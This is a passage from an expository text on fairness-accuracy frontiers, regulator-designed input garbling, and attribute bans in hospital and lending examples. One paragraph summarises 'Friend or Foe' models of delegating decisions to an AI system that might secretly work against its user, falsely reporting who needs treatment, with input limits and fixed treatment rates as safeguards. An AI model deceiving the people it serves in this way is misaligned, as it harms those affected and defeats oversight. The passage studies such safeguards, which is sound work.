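The first step of the proof shows that the frontier lies on the edge of the feasible set. From any pair inside the set, both errors can be reduced by the same small amount, which leaves the gap unchanged, so the new pair dominates the original. Every pair on the Pareto frontier is also on this frontier, because a pair that dominated it would have to lower one group's error without raising the other's, which no feasible pair can do.

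When the inputs are balanced, the rest of the edge is not on the frontier, which leaves only the Pareto frontier. At a pair just beyond group r's best point, group b is the worse-off group, and its error is even higher than at that point. Another model can lower group b's error without changing group r's. This also narrows the gap, so the first pair is not on the frontier. The same argument applies beyond group b's best point with the groups swapped.

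With r-skewed inputs, this argument fails at one end. Group b has the higher error even at its own best point, where its error is as low as the inputs allow, so narrowing the gap further requires raising group r's error. If the edge slopes upwards from there, group b's error rises too, but more slowly. Any model that is better for both groups then has a wider gap, so it doesn't dominate. The formal proof uses a line with a slope between 0 and 1 through such a pair of errors. Any dominating pair would have to lie below this line, where no pair is feasible. The extra stretch ends where the two errors are equal or, if the feasible set doesn't extend that far, where the gap is smallest.

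One can also follow the frontier by starting with the model that is best for group r and changing one decision at a time. Each step takes a record on which the two groups have different best decisions and switches it to group b's best decision, beginning where group b gains most relative to the harm to group r. After the last switch, the model is the best one for group b.

If the inputs are balanced, the frontier ends there. If they are r-skewed, it can continue through records on which both groups have the same best decision. Each further switch causes mistakes in both groups, starting with the switches that harm group r most relative to group b. In Example A, the groups have different best decisions only for patients with the symptom. In Example B, following the test is best for both groups, so every step along the frontier adds deliberate mistakes.

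The theorem helps to judge proposals that would raise both groups' errors for the sake of equality, such as dropping an input that improves predictions for both. If the inputs are skewed, people may disagree about such a proposal simply because they care about equality to different degrees. If the inputs are balanced, even the strongest concern for equality cannot justify it, because some other model does at least as well on each group's error and on equality, and better on at least one of the three. This conclusion applies to whoever chooses the model. A regulator who controls only the inputs also has to consider how the developer will respond.

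### Where balance and skew come from

Inputs tend to be balanced when they relate to the outcome differently in the two groups. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) prove this for linear regression, where the loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Each group has its own true coefficients, but the noise in the outcome has the same variance, σ², in both. The best model for group r has an error of σ² in group r, and σ² plus a penalty for using the wrong coefficients in group b. The reverse holds for group b's best model, so under each group's best model, that group has a lower error than the other.

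The earlier example, in which a science background is a good sign for minority applicants and a bad sign for other applicants, is another balanced case. A rule that picks scientists misclassifies 20 percent of the minority applicants and at least 60 percent of the others. A rule that picks people from finance misclassifies 80 percent of the minority applicants and at most 40 percent of the others.

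Skew arises when an input has the same relation to the outcome in both groups but is a noisier measure for one of them. The same model is then best for both groups, but its error is higher for the group with more noise. Liang and colleagues give two examples. Past health care costs predict medical needs better for White patients than for Black patients, and SAT scores predict college grades better for students from high-income families.

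Real inputs can differ between groups in both ways at once. In the regression model, suppose that group b has both noisier outcomes and different coefficients. Group r then has the lower error at its own best point. It also has the lower error at group b's best point if the difference in noise is larger than the extra error group r gets from using group b's model instead of its own. So a difference in noise alone isn't enough to establish skew.

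Better data may not remove skew. If a lender knows enough about its borrowers, their group may add nothing to the prediction of default. Both groups then have the same best model, and the inputs are skewed unless that model is also the most equal one. Suppose that 10 percent of borrowers with a clean record default and 40 percent of those with a patchy record, whatever their group. Approving everybody minimises the mistakes in both groups. If 80 percent of group r but only 20 percent of group b have clean records, the errors are 0.16 and 0.34. Group b has the higher error because more of its members have patchy records, which make default harder to predict. The conflict disappears entirely only if the groups are alike in both their records and their outcomes. Every model then has the same error for both groups, and the frontier is a single point.

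Skew also depends on how much each kind of mistake counts. Suppose that in Example A, failing to treat a patient who needs it counts twice as much as treating one who doesn't. Treating nobody is still best for group r, with errors of (0.30, 1.00), and treating the patients with the symptom is still best for group b, with errors of (0.35, 0.45). Group r now has the lower error at both points, so the inputs have become r-skewed even though the patients and the symptom have not changed. The frontier now continues to about (0.46, 0.46), which the hospital reaches by also treating 22 percent of the patients without the symptom. Two regulators who weigh mistakes differently could therefore disagree about whether the same data are skewed.

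The theorem still holds if the regulator compares the groups' errors by their ratio instead of their difference, although the frontier becomes larger. But comparing the best points is no longer enough if the regulator judges equality by something other than the errors, such as the share of each group that gets treatment. Liu and colleagues study this case using one loss for accuracy and another for fairness. They show that if the feasible set has no sharp corners, the frontier equals the Pareto frontier only when every pair on the Pareto frontier is perfectly fair. Otherwise, a regulator who cares enough about fairness may have reason to choose a less accurate model.

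In Example B, however, judging models by treatment rates would remove the conflict. Half of each group tests positive, so every model based on the test treats the same share of each group. A regulator concerned only with treatment rates and accuracy would not object to (0, 0.4), even though all the mistakes are in group b.

In practice, developers can only approach the frontier, because they estimate their models from samples. Fallah and colleagues find that the extra error from estimation can be much larger for one group than for the other. For linear models and a fixed data-collection budget, they find that the developer should generally take more data from a group whose errors have more weight and whose inputs vary more. If the groups' coefficients are very different and the developer must also estimate how the inputs vary, more equal sample sizes work better.

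### What the protected attribute adds

If the model can use group membership as an input, the hospital can choose a separate rule for each group, so its decisions about group r don't affect group b's error. In Example A, group r's error can be anything from 0.15 to 0.85 and group b's anything from 0.30 to 0.70, in any combination. The feasible set is a rectangle, as it is with any inputs when each group can have its own model.

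One corner of the rectangle gives both groups their lowest possible errors. The frontier is the straight line from that corner to the most equal point.

| Inputs | Best point for group r | Best point for group b | Most equal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A, symptom only | (0.15, 0.50) | (0.35, 0.30) | (0.325, 0.325) |
| Example A, symptom and group | (0.15, 0.30) | (0.15, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.30) |
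| Example B, test only | (0, 0.40) | (0, 0.40) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Example B, test and group | (0, 0.40) | (0, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.40) |

In Example A with the attribute, group b is worse off along the whole frontier, but its error is always 0.30, the lowest it can be. Only group r's error changes, from 0.15 at one end to 0.30 at the other. Liang and colleagues prove that whenever the model can use the attribute, the worse-off group has its lowest possible error everywhere on the frontier. The developer can then choose only how many extra mistakes to accept in the better-off group to narrow the gap.

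Adding the attribute makes the inputs in Example A skewed, because group r now has the lower error at the point that is best for both groups. But the most equal point improves from (0.325, 0.325) to (0.30, 0.30), so skew is not in itself a sign of worse inputs. Narrowing the gap now makes decisions less accurate for group r but not for group b.

In Example B, the attribute doesn't change the best points, because following the test was already best for both groups. But it does allow lower error rates if a regulator wants them to be equal. Without the attribute, the hospital can equalize errors only by ignoring the test for everybody, which gives (0.5, 0.5). With it, the hospital can follow the test for group b and deliberately make the wrong decision for 40 percent of group r. The result, (0.4, 0.4), dominates (0.5, 0.5), but it would be hard to defend to the patients in group r, whose test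 is always right.

If the hospital has a fixed number of places, treating more patients from one group leaves fewer places for the other, so the hospital can no longer choose the two groups' errors independently. The general theorem still applies to the pairs of errors that remain possible, but the worse-off group's error may no longer stay constant along the frontier.

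## What a regulator can achieve by controlling inputs alone

When a regulator controls only the inputs, a developer with other aims chooses the model. Liang and colleagues treat this as a game between the two and work out how much of the fairness-accuracy frontier the regulator can still reach.

### The input-design game

The game has three steps:

1. The regulator commits to a garbling, which turns each person's record x into a message t. The developer knows how the garbling works.
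2. The developer receives each person's message but not the record behind it.
3. The developer chooses a decision for each message.

The accuracy-minded developer minimises α(r) · e(r) + α(b) · e(b), where both weights are positive. If the weights equal the groups' shares of the population, this total is the average error. The developer can also choose other weights. For example, if members of group b are wealthier and take out larger loans, a bank loses more by wrongly refusing them, so it gives their errors extra weight.

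The total is a sum over messages, so the developer can deal with each message separately. For message t, it picks the decision d that minimises

Σ_{y,g} (α(g) / p(g)) · P(Y = y, G = g | T = t) · ℓ(d, y)

where p(g) is group g's share of the population. When the weights equal these shares, the fraction α(g) / p(g) is 1 and the formula is just the average loss among people with message t. If every mistake counts equally, a hospital with these weights treats the patients with a given message whenever more than half of them need treatment.

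In Example A, 58 percent of patients with the symptom need treatment, so a hospital that sees the symptom treats all of them and gets errors of (0.35, 0.30). A regulator seeking equality would prefer (0.325, 0.325), which requires treating only seven in eight of them. It can achieve this by deleting the symptom from the records of a randomly chosen one in eight of these patients. The hospital knows about the deletions but not whose records they affect. It still treats everyone with a recorded symptom, but it treats nobody without one, because only 25 percent of those patients need treatment. The two errors are now equal, although the hospital cares only about accuracy and the regulator has imposed no rule on its model.

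### The limit on what the regulator can reach

The regulator's power has a limit, which depends on how well the developer could do with no information about individuals. The developer would then have to make the same decision for everybody, and its lowest possible loss would be

e₀ = min over d of { α(r) · E[ℓ(d, Y) | G = r] + α(b) · E[ℓ(d, Y) | G = b] }

The central lemma in the analysis by Liang and colleagues is that some garbling leads to a pair of group errors if and only if the pair is feasible and

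α(r) · e(r) + α(b) · e(b) ≤ e₀.

The regulator can reach every feasible pair that leaves the developer no worse off than it would be with no information. On a graph of the two errors, these are the feasible pairs on or below a straight line through the feasible set. In Example A, a hospital with no information treats nobody and has an average error of 0.395, so the regulator can reach any feasible pair with an average error of 0.395 or less.

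One half of the proof is that no garbling can raise the developer's loss above e₀, because the developer can always ignore the messages and make the same decision for everybody.

For the other half, take any feasible pair within the limit. Some model produces that pair. The regulator can run this model on the full records and give the developer only its output, a recommendation to treat or not to treat. It remains to show that the developer will follow the recommendations.

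Following every recommendation differs from treating nobody only for patients whose recommendation is "treat". So if following every recommendation is at least as good overall as treating nobody, "treat" must be worth following. Likewise, "don't treat" is worth following if following every recommendation is at least as good overall as treating everybody. The limit e₀ is the lower of the losses from treating nobody and treating everybody, so any pair within the limit meets both conditions.

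The proof relies on a far more intrusive kind of input control than a ban. The regulator needs the full records and a model of its own, and it gives the developer little more than finished decisions. Liang and colleagues allow any garbling, including random garbling, and leave open what a regulator could achieve under stricter rules, such as one that forbids randomness. That rule would make equal errors impossible in Example A, because the regulator could only reveal the symptom, which leads to (0.35, 0.30), or hide it, which leads to (0.15, 0.50).

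### When input control is as good as choosing the model

The lemma also shows that the regulator can reach exactly those pairs on the frontier that lie within the limit. There is always at least one, because an accuracy-minded developer with full disclosure chooses a pair on the frontier.

To find out whether the regulator can reach the whole frontier, it is enough to check two points, by a result that Liang and colleagues call Proposition 5:

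- If the inputs are group-balanced, the regulator can reach the whole frontier if and only if both groups' best points are within the limit.
- If the inputs are r-skewed, the regulator can reach the whole frontier if and only if group r's best point and the most equal point are within the limit.

These are the two ends of the frontier in each case. Between the groups' best points, the frontier is either straight or bends towards lower errors, so no pair of errors on it is worse for the developer than the worse of the two ends. On the extra stretch that skewed inputs create, both errors normally rise towards the most equal point, so that point is the worst for the developer.

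When these conditions hold, a regulator who controls the inputs can get the same result as one who writes the model. They hold in Example A. Group b's best point has an average error of 0.315, and group r's best point is at the limit of 0.395, because the hospital chooses that point when it has no information. They also hold in Example B, where the most equal point, (0.5, 0.5), is at the limit and the regulator can reach it by withholding the test.

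### A rare condition

Input control can also fail completely. Suppose a hospital predicts who has a condition, with group membership as the only input and every mistake counting equally. The condition affects 2 percent of group r and 6 percent of group b, and the groups are equal in size.

Predicting "no" for everybody gives an error of 0.02 for group r and 0.06 for group b. Group b's error cannot go below 0.06, so to equalize the errors, the hospital would have to raise group r's error to 0.06 by predicting "yes" for one in 24 members of group r, chosen at random, almost all of whom are healthy. Its average error would rise from 0.04 to 0.06. The regulator could send a "yes" message for these people, but the hospital would know that only 2 percent of them have the condition and would predict "no" anyway.

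No garbling changes the outcome here, because the hospital makes the same predictions with the input as without it and so loses nothing by ignoring whatever the regulator sends. More generally, the regulator can reduce the developer's accuracy by at most the difference between the developer's loss with no information and its loss with full disclosure. In Example A this difference is 0.08, and equal errors require giving up only 0.01.

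Rare conditions often leave little leverage, because a prediction of "no" is nearly always right. But leverage also depends on how much each kind of mistake counts. Suppose missing a case counts 20 times as much as a false alarm. With no information, the hospital still predicts "no" for everybody, which now gives (0.40, 1.20), an average of 0.80. If it knows the groups, it predicts "yes" for everybody in group b and gets (0.40, 0.94), an average of 0.67. The input is now worth 0.13 to the hospital.

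The regulator can use this by sending the same "yes" message for everyone in group b and about 45 percent of group r. The hospital cannot tell these people apart, and just enough of them have the condition to make "yes" worth predicting. The errors become (0.66, 0.94), which cuts the gap from 0.54 to 0.28. The regulator still cannot achieve full equality, at (0.94, 0.94).

The same limit appears in real data. Liang and colleagues used hospital records to predict which patients had very high health needs. Predicting that nobody did was wrong for about 2 percent of White patients and 6 percent of Black patients. By controlling inputs alone, a regulator could not get a hospital that minimises average error to the most equal point on the frontier. In their other data set, on patients with diabetes, 46 percent later returned to hospital, and a regulator could reach the whole frontier.

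### More than two decisions

The lemma assumes that the developer chooses between two decisions. The results about the frontier hold for any finite number of decisions, but Liang and colleagues leave open what controlling inputs can achieve with three or more.

The second half of the proof fails with three decisions. With only two, a hospital that rejects the recommendation "treat" ends up treating nobody. But suppose there are three, and the regulator's recommendations correctly identify who can go home but swap medication and surgery. Following them may be better than sending everybody home, but the hospital would do even better by swapping the two back. Recommendations can therefore be better than no information and still not be worth following. The limit e₀ still holds, but the regulator may not be able to achieve everything within it. This matters in lending, where many lenders choose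 an interest rate as well as whether to approve a loan.

A related theory is not limited to two decisions. Doval and Smolin (2021), in *Persuasion and Welfare*, consider a population made up of several types of people and an observer whose beliefs about them affect their welfare. They characterise every combination of welfare levels, one for each type, that some information policy can produce. They find the Pareto frontier of these combinations by solving a series of ordinary persuasion problems, in each of which a planner maximises a weighted average of the types' welfare.

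In one of their examples, an online platform can tell a seller about consumers' types but not how much each consumer would pay. Sixty percent of consumers are the low type, who tend to value the product less, and the rest are the high type. With no information, the seller charges everybody 2. Average consumer surplus, the value of what people buy minus the price, is then 0.2 for the low type and 0.6 for the high type. Now suppose the platform splits consumers into two pools. The first holds 40 percent of consumers, and three quarters of them are the low type. The second is half low and half high. If the seller resolves ties in consumers' favour, it charges 1 in the first pool and 2 in the second. Average surplus rises to 0.4 for the low type and 0.8 for the high type, so both types gain when the platform reveals only part of the information.

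Doval and Smolin study a somewhat different question. Their planner can reveal anything about people's types, whereas a regulator of inputs has to work with existing records that may predict the outcome poorly. They also look for policies that are good for every type, and do not treat the gap between groups as a separate concern.

### Unknown aims and several developers

The regulator in the model knows the weights that the developer gives to the two groups' errors. Liang and colleagues leave open what happens when the regulator doesn't know them, or when several developers have different weights. A mistake about the weights can be serious. The garbling that equalises errors in Example A works when the hospital weights the groups by size, 0.3 for r and 0.7 for b. But if the hospital gives group r a weight of 0.6 and group b a weight of 0.4, the symptom is of no use to it, and it treats nobody,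 whatever the regulator reveals.

If both hospitals receive the same messages, a recommendation works for both only if it is within both hospitals' limits. The only pair on the frontier within both limits is (0.15, 0.50), where neither hospital treats anyone. The regulator could garble the records differently for each hospital only if it knew which hospital has which weights.

Two versions of a paper on delegating decisions to AI systems study a more extreme uncertainty. The person relying on the AI system doesn't know whether it shares their aims or works against them, or how the additional inputs relate to the outcome. In the first version, *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), the choice of inputs is the only safeguard. Suppose 25 percent of patients need a treatment, and the AI system receives one attribute, which separates 1 percent of patients from the other 99 percent. A system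 working against the person can falsely report that everyone in the small group needs treatment. It cannot credibly report that most of the large group does, because that would contradict the known 25 percent rate. So it can cause wrong treatment for at most 1 percent of patients, but an honest system can also help at most 1 percent.

The revised version, *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), adds a second safeguard, a fixed treatment rate for each group. In one example, treatment helps four ninths of a group and harms the rest. Treating a patient adds 1 to the payoff if it helps them and subtracts 1 if it harms them. With unrestricted inputs and a treatment rate of 4/9, the payoff per patient ranges from −4/9 to 4/9. Without the fixed rate, a hostile system could treat only the patients who would be harmed, and all of them, lowering the payoff to −5/9.

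Limiting the inputs as well as the treatment rate narrows the range of payoffs further. If the inputs can never show that a patient's chance of benefit is below one third, and the treatment rate is 1/6, the payoff ranges from −1/18 to 1/6. Someone who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 would rather treat nobody than use the system with unrestricted inputs, but would use it with the limited ones. The payoffs in this model do not depend on equality between groups, but the result still suggests that a regulator who doesn't know a developer's aims may need to control how many people receive each decision as well as the inputs.

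When there are several developers, one developer's decisions can also change which people the next one sees. Akkar (2025), in *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets*, studies a seller who visits buyers one by one until somebody accepts. No buyer knows how many others have already refused. Credit markets can work similarly when a borrower applies to one bank after another. Better information can make such a market less efficient, because it can lead a buyer to accept an offer they would otherwise have refused, and they may not realise how many earlier refusals count against it.

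A regulator in this model may therefore want to coarsen the buyers' information. Akkar finds that the best coarsening makes each buyer accept only offers that would be worth taking even if every other buyer had refused them. The model doesn't measure errors by group, but it shows that a regulator cannot always design a garbling for one lender at a time, because how a bank should interpret an applicant's message depends on which applicants other banks have turned away.

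### Outside data and an uncertain population

In the input-design game, the developer learns about individuals only through the regulator's messages. This seems the assumption least likely to hold in practice, and Liang and colleagues do not consider a developer with other data. If the hospital in Example A can examine its patients for the symptom, deleting the symptom from one in eight records has no effect. The hospital treats everyone with the symptom, and the errors return to (0.35, 0.30).

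Outside data reduce the regulator's leverage because they let the developer achieve a lower loss when it ignores the messages. The limit is then the loss with the outside data alone, which may be well below e₀. Even this limit may overstate what the regulator can achieve, because the developer can check each recommendation against what it already knows about that person. In the rare-condition example where misses carry a high loss, the regulator's leverage came from mixing members of group r in with group b. If the hospital can work out who belongs to which group, it will again predict "no" for group r. Ordinary data can reveal a good deal about protected attributes, as Gillis found with mortgage records.

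The model also assumes that the regulator and the developer both know the true population, including how the inputs relate to the outcome in each group, but real regulators have only samples. *Inference for an algorithmic fairness-accuracy frontier* (Molinari and Liu, 2025) gives a way to estimate the frontier from finite data and to test whether excluding the protected attribute is best.

A larger sample doesn't help when some people's outcomes are missing. A lender, for example, learns who repays only among the people it approves. Liu and colleagues work out what can still be learned about the frontier from such data. When accuracy is measured by classification error and equality by the difference in treatment rates, as is common, they need no assumption about how the lender selected people. If the lender's current model is off the frontier whatever the missing outcomes are, they can construct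 a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less equal in every case. They can estimate the frontier itself if approval was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same record.

To control inputs, the regulator must also estimate how common the outcome is in each group, including among people the lender refused, because the limit e₀ depends on these rates. If refused applicants are riskier than the regulator believes, the regulator may think a recommendation to approve some of them is worth following when the lender does not.

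### Developers who care about equality, and developers who are biased

A developer that already cares about equality is sometimes easier to regulate. In the original rare-condition example, suppose the hospital minimises its average error plus some multiple of the gap. If that multiple is above one half, the hospital prefers (0.06, 0.06) to (0.02, 0.06) and will choose equal errors by itself, provided it knows which group each patient belongs to.

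The general case is harder to analyze, and Liang and colleagues leave it open. Another mistake in group r may narrow or widen the gap, depending on the decisions about everyone else, so the developer can no longer deal with each message separately. It also matters whether the developer commits to a model in advance or decides after seeing the messages. The pairs it prefers to no information no longer lie on one side of a straight line. The same difficulties arise if the developer and the regulator measure losses differently, for instance if a bank counts lost profit and the regulator counts wrongful refusals.

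In an appendix, Liang and colleagues analyse a biased developer who wants a low error for group r but a high one for group b, so α(b) is negative. The regulator can still reach exactly those feasible pairs that the developer likes at least as much as having no information, but the best of these pairs may no longer be on the original frontier. An accuracy-minded developer never objects to a change that lowers one group's error without raising the other's, but a biased developer may object if the change helps the group it wants to harm.

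Suppose the hospital in Example A is biased and gives equal weight to lowering group r's error and raising group b's. If it receives both the symptom and the group, it treats nobody in group r and only the patients without the symptom in group b. The errors for groups r and b are then (0.15, 0.70), whereas a hospital aiming for accuracy could achieve (0.15, 0.30) with the same inputs. If it receives only the symptom, it treats nobody, and the errors are (0.15, 0.50). No garbling of the two inputs can improve on that pair. Liang and colleagues show that when the bias is milder, it can still be best for the regulator to provide some information about group membership.

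## When banning the attribute helps and when it harms

Whether a ban on the protected attribute is a good idea depends on the alternative. The public debate usually compares a ban with full disclosure. A regulator who can garble the inputs has a further option, which is to use the attribute to prepare the data without ever showing it to the developer. In Example A, where an accuracy-minded hospital decides whom to treat, the three rules lead to these results:

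| What the hospital receives | Group errors (r, b) | Equality gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom only (ban) | (0.35, 0.30) | 0.05 | 0.315 |
| Symptom and group (full disclosure) | (0.15, 0.30) | 0.15 | 0.255 |
| Recommendations with noise for group r | (0.30, 0.30) | 0 | 0.30 |

### A ban compared with full disclosure

Under the ban, the hospital treats everyone with the symptom, which suits group b but not group r, where only 30 percent of patients with the symptom need treatment. With full disclosure, the hospital treats nobody in group r and still treats group b patients with the symptom. Group r's error falls from 0.35 to 0.15, while group b's stays at 0.30.

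Disclosure raises neither group's error, but it triples the gap. An equality-seeking regulator who could choose only between these two rules would choose the ban. Other regulators would choose it only if they cared a lot about the gap. The weighted formula introduced earlier, where lower is better, gives 0.35γ(r) + 0.30γ(b) + 0.05γ(f) for the ban and 0.15γ(r) + 0.30γ(b) + 0.15γ(f) for disclosure. The ban is better only if γ(f) is more than twice γ(r).

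A developer who maximizes accuracy and can use every input, including the sensitive attribute, gives each group the model with the lowest error for that group. Banning the attribute therefore cannot lower either group's error. It can narrow the gap in error between the groups only by raising error more for the group that would otherwise be better off.

The developer's weights determine which group bears the added errors. The hospital described earlier that gives group r a weight of 0.6 treats nobody if it sees only the symptom, because that rule suits the group with more weight. The ban therefore leads to (0.15, 0.50), while full disclosure still leads to (0.15, 0.30), so the added errors all fall on the other group. The ban now widens the gap from 0.15 to 0.35, and even an equality-seeking regulator prefers disclosure.

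A lower error for a group also doesn't necessarily benefit its members. In group r, every patient who needs treatment has the symptom. Under the ban, the hospital treats all of these patients, along with many who don't need it. With full disclosure, it treats no one in group r. Disclosure lowers the group's error only because the loss counts an unnecessary treatment as heavily as a missed case. If a missed case counted more than 7/3 times as much as an unnecessary treatment, a hospital that knew the groups would treat the group r patients with the symptom too. In the audit of the online lender, more accurate predictions would likewise have meant fewer approvals for Black borrowers.

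### A ban compared with the best garbling

Proposition 6 of Liang and colleagues is about a different comparison, namely whether a regulator who may garble all the inputs, including the attribute, does better than one who may garble only the other inputs. It assumes that both groups' best points without the attribute lie within the developer's limit, which is the loss the developer would have with no information.

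Under that condition, the following two statements are equivalent:

- For every pair of errors on the frontier that the regulator can reach without the attribute, there is a pair the regulator can reach with it that dominates the original.
- The other inputs are strictly group-balanced, meaning that each group has a strictly lower error than the other at its own best point.

So if the other inputs are strictly balanced, every regulator who accepts the dominance rule does strictly better when the attribute is available for garbling. Strict balance excludes the case where one model is best for both groups and gives them equal errors. The attribute can't help in that case, because the frontier is a single point and there is no conflict to resolve.

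The proof starts from the fact that the attribute does not change the lowest error possible for either group. The best model for group r depends only on the members of group r, so it doesn't matter whether the model can tell them apart from anyone else. The attribute lets one model achieve the lowest error for both groups at the same time.

In Example A, the frontier runs from (0.15, 0.50) to (0.35, 0.30) without the attribute and from (0.15, 0.30) to (0.30, 0.30) with it. Every pair on the new frontier gives group b an error of 0.30. The only pair on the old frontier that does so is (0.35, 0.30), which lies beyond the end of the new one, so the two frontiers have no pair in common. This proves the result, because a regulator with the attribute can still do everything that was possible without it. Some pair on the new frontier must therefore dominate any old pair that is not on it.

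If the inputs are r-skewed, the frontiers share a pair, group b's best point. Group b already has its lowest error there, and group r's error is no higher than group b's. With the attribute, the regulator could reduce group r's error further, but this would widen the gap, so the new pair would not dominate the old one. A regulator who prefers group b's best point to every other pair on the new frontier gains nothing from the attribute.

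That one regulator makes the claim about every regulator false, but others may still gain a lot. In Example B, the frontier runs from (0, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5) without the attribute and from (0, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.4) with it. A utilitarian chooses (0, 0.4) either way, so they lose nothing from a ban. Under a ban, an equality-seeking regulator has to accept (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0.4, 0.4), or 100 more wrong decisions for every 1,000 patients.

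A ban can also hurt regulators with less extreme views. Suppose a regulator gives each group's errors a weight of 1. Under a ban, this regulator would prefer another outcome to (0, 0.4) only if its weight on the gap were above 1.5. When the model can use the attribute, a weight above 1 is enough, because equality no longer requires extra mistakes in group b. The ban therefore leaves such a regulator worse off whenever its weight on the gap is above 1.

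The side condition is needed only for the claim that balance is necessary. When it fails, the attribute still helps every regulator if the inputs are strictly balanced, and may do so even if they are skewed. For example, suppose that in Example A a missed case counts twice as much as an unnecessary treatment, which makes the inputs r-skewed, and that the hospital gives group r 95 percent of the weight. With the symptom alone, the hospital treats nobody, whatever the regulator reveals, and the errors are (0.30, 1.00). With the attribute added, the errors can be (0.30, 0.45), which every regulator prefers.

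### What the theorem does not imply

In the abstract of the published article, Liang and colleagues write that banning group identity is "strictly suboptimal" when inputs are not group-skewed. They say in a footnote that this result does not, in general, rank a ban against full disclosure, so it is not a general recommendation to lift bans and give developers the attribute. In Example A, the inputs are strictly balanced, but an equality-seeking regulator still prefers the ban to full disclosure.

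Skewed inputs do not justify a ban. A regulator who is free to garble the inputs can always delete the attribute, so a ban can at best match the best garbling. Skew means only that at least one regulator who accepts the dominance rule, such as the utilitarian in Example B, would lose nothing from a ban.

A ban can therefore be the better choice only when the regulator's options are limited. The main limitation would be that the regulator lacks the data, skill or legal authority to use the attribute to alter the data.

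### Adding noise for one group

In Example A, the regulator gets from full disclosure to equal errors by turning each patient's record into a recommendation. It starts with the best decision given both the symptom and the group, which is "don't treat" for everyone in group r and "treat" for group b patients with the symptom. It then reverses some of group r's recommendations at random and leaves group b's unchanged.

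Let q be the probability that a patient in group r gets the right recommendation for their record. Group r's error is 0.15 if all its recommendations are right and 0.85 if all are reversed, so equal errors require

0.15q + 0.85(1 − q) = 0.30,

which gives q = 0.55/0.70, or about 0.79. In general, q is the highest possible error for group r minus group b's lowest error, divided by the difference between group r's highest and lowest errors. If even group r's highest error is below group b's lowest, the formula is negative and q is set to zero. The regulator then reverses every recommendation for group r, and some gap remains.

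This works only if the hospital follows the recommendations. Out of 1,000 patients, about 414 get the recommendation "treat". About 64 of them are in group r, and about 10 of those need treatment. The other 350 are in group b, and 245 of those need treatment. Overall, about 61 percent of the 414 need treatment, so the hospital treats all of them. Among the 586 patients who get the recommendation "don't treat", about 24 percent need treatment, so the hospital follows that recommendation too.

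The hospital must not know which group each patient belongs to. Only 15 percent of the group r patients with a "treat" recommendation need treatment, so a hospital that could identify group r patients would ignore the recommendation for them. The arrangement resembles a ban for the hospital, which never sees the attribute, but the regulator used the attribute to prepare the data.

Noise can work without this secrecy if it leaves the input useful for both groups. In Example B, the regulator reverses 40 percent of group r's test results, so that the test is right for 60 percent of each group. The hospital would still follow a test that is right 60 percent of the time, even if it knew each patient's group.

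A regulator can also add less noise. If q is about 0.86 in Example A, the errors are (0.25, 0.30). The gap is 0.05, the same as under the ban, but group r's error is 0.25 instead of 0.35. The ban therefore leads to ten more mistakes per 100 patients in group r than a gap of 0.05 requires.

Random reversal is the simplest way to reach a given pair of errors, but it isn't always the least harmful to patients. The regulator could instead recommend treatment for three quarters of the group r patients who have the symptom and for nobody else in that group. The errors are still (0.30, 0.30), and the hospital still follows the recommendations. With random reversal, about 12 percent of group r miss treatment they need and 18 percent get treatment they don't need. With the targeted version, the figures are about 4 and 26 percent. A regulator who worries more about missed treatment should prefer the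 targeted version, though it would be better to include that concern in the loss from the start.

### When to disclose and when to add noise

Proposition 7 of Liang and colleagues gives the best garbling for a regulator who uses the weighted formula. If the regulator gives more weight to the error of the favoured group (the one with the lower error under full disclosure) than to the gap between the two groups' errors, full disclosure is best. If the gap has more weight, the best garbling adds noise for the favoured group until the errors are equal or as close as possible. If the weights are the same, both options are equally good. The proposition assumes that the most equal point with the attribute is within the developer's limit.

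The reason is short. When the attribute is available, group b's error is constant along the frontier, and group r's is never higher. The regulator's total cost is

γ(r) · e(r) + γ(b) · e(b) + γ(f) · (e(b) − e(r)) = (γ(r) − γ(f)) · e(r) + a constant.

The regulator wants e(r) to be as small as possible if γ(r) is larger than γ(f), and as large as the frontier allows if γ(f) is larger.

With this formula, a regulator never strictly prefers an intermediate amount of noise, but a regulator with a different kind of aim might. For example, one who wants the lowest average error with a gap of at most 0.05 would choose (0.25, 0.30) in Example A.

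In Example A, a utilitarian chooses full disclosure. A Rawlsian is indifferent between disclosure and noise, because the higher error is 0.30 in both cases. A regulator whose weight on the gap is between one and two times its weight on group r's error ranks noise first, full disclosure second and the ban last. If the weight on the gap is more than twice the weight on group r's error, the regulator prefers the ban to full disclosure but still ranks noise first.

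More generally, if a regulator who uses the weighted formula prefers a ban to full disclosure, the formula must give the gap more weight than the favoured group's error, because otherwise full disclosure would be the best rule. In that case, noise is at least as good as the ban (Proposition 7). Anyone who supports a ban to make errors more equal should therefore support noise at least as much, if the law permits it and the assumption about the developer's limit holds.

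The limit can prevent full equality. When the hospital gives group r a weight of 0.6, its weighted error is 0.29 with no information and would be 0.30 if both groups had errors of 0.30. The regulator can therefore raise group r's error only to about 0.283 before the hospital stops following the recommendations. The remaining gap of less than 0.02 is still far smaller than the gap of 0.35 under the ban.

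### The objection that this levels down

Compared with full disclosure, noise doubles group r's error in Example A without reducing group b's. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, or achieving fairness by "breaking the system". They object to any method that makes the better-off group worse off when doing so isn't what helps the worse-off group. The noise in Proposition 7 always fits that description. Full disclosure already gives the worse-off group its lowest possible error, so adding noise can only increase error.

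Mittelstadt and colleagues reject levelling down for several reasons. It harms people arbitrarily where accuracy is valuable in itself, as in medicine, where a less accurate cancer screen misses more cancers. It fails to show equal concern for the people affected, and it can stigmatise groups and weaken solidarity. It also conflicts with many theories of justice. Prioritarians want to help the worse off most, and sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, but neither has a reason to harm one group if no one else gains.

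The natural reply is that the noise follows from the regulator's stated aim. Under Proposition 7, noise is the best choice only for regulators who care more about reducing the gap by a point than about reducing the favoured group's error by a point. Full disclosure is best for everyone else. The experiments mentioned earlier found that some people do care more about the gap. Someone who finds the noise unacceptable has learned that they care less about the gap than they thought.

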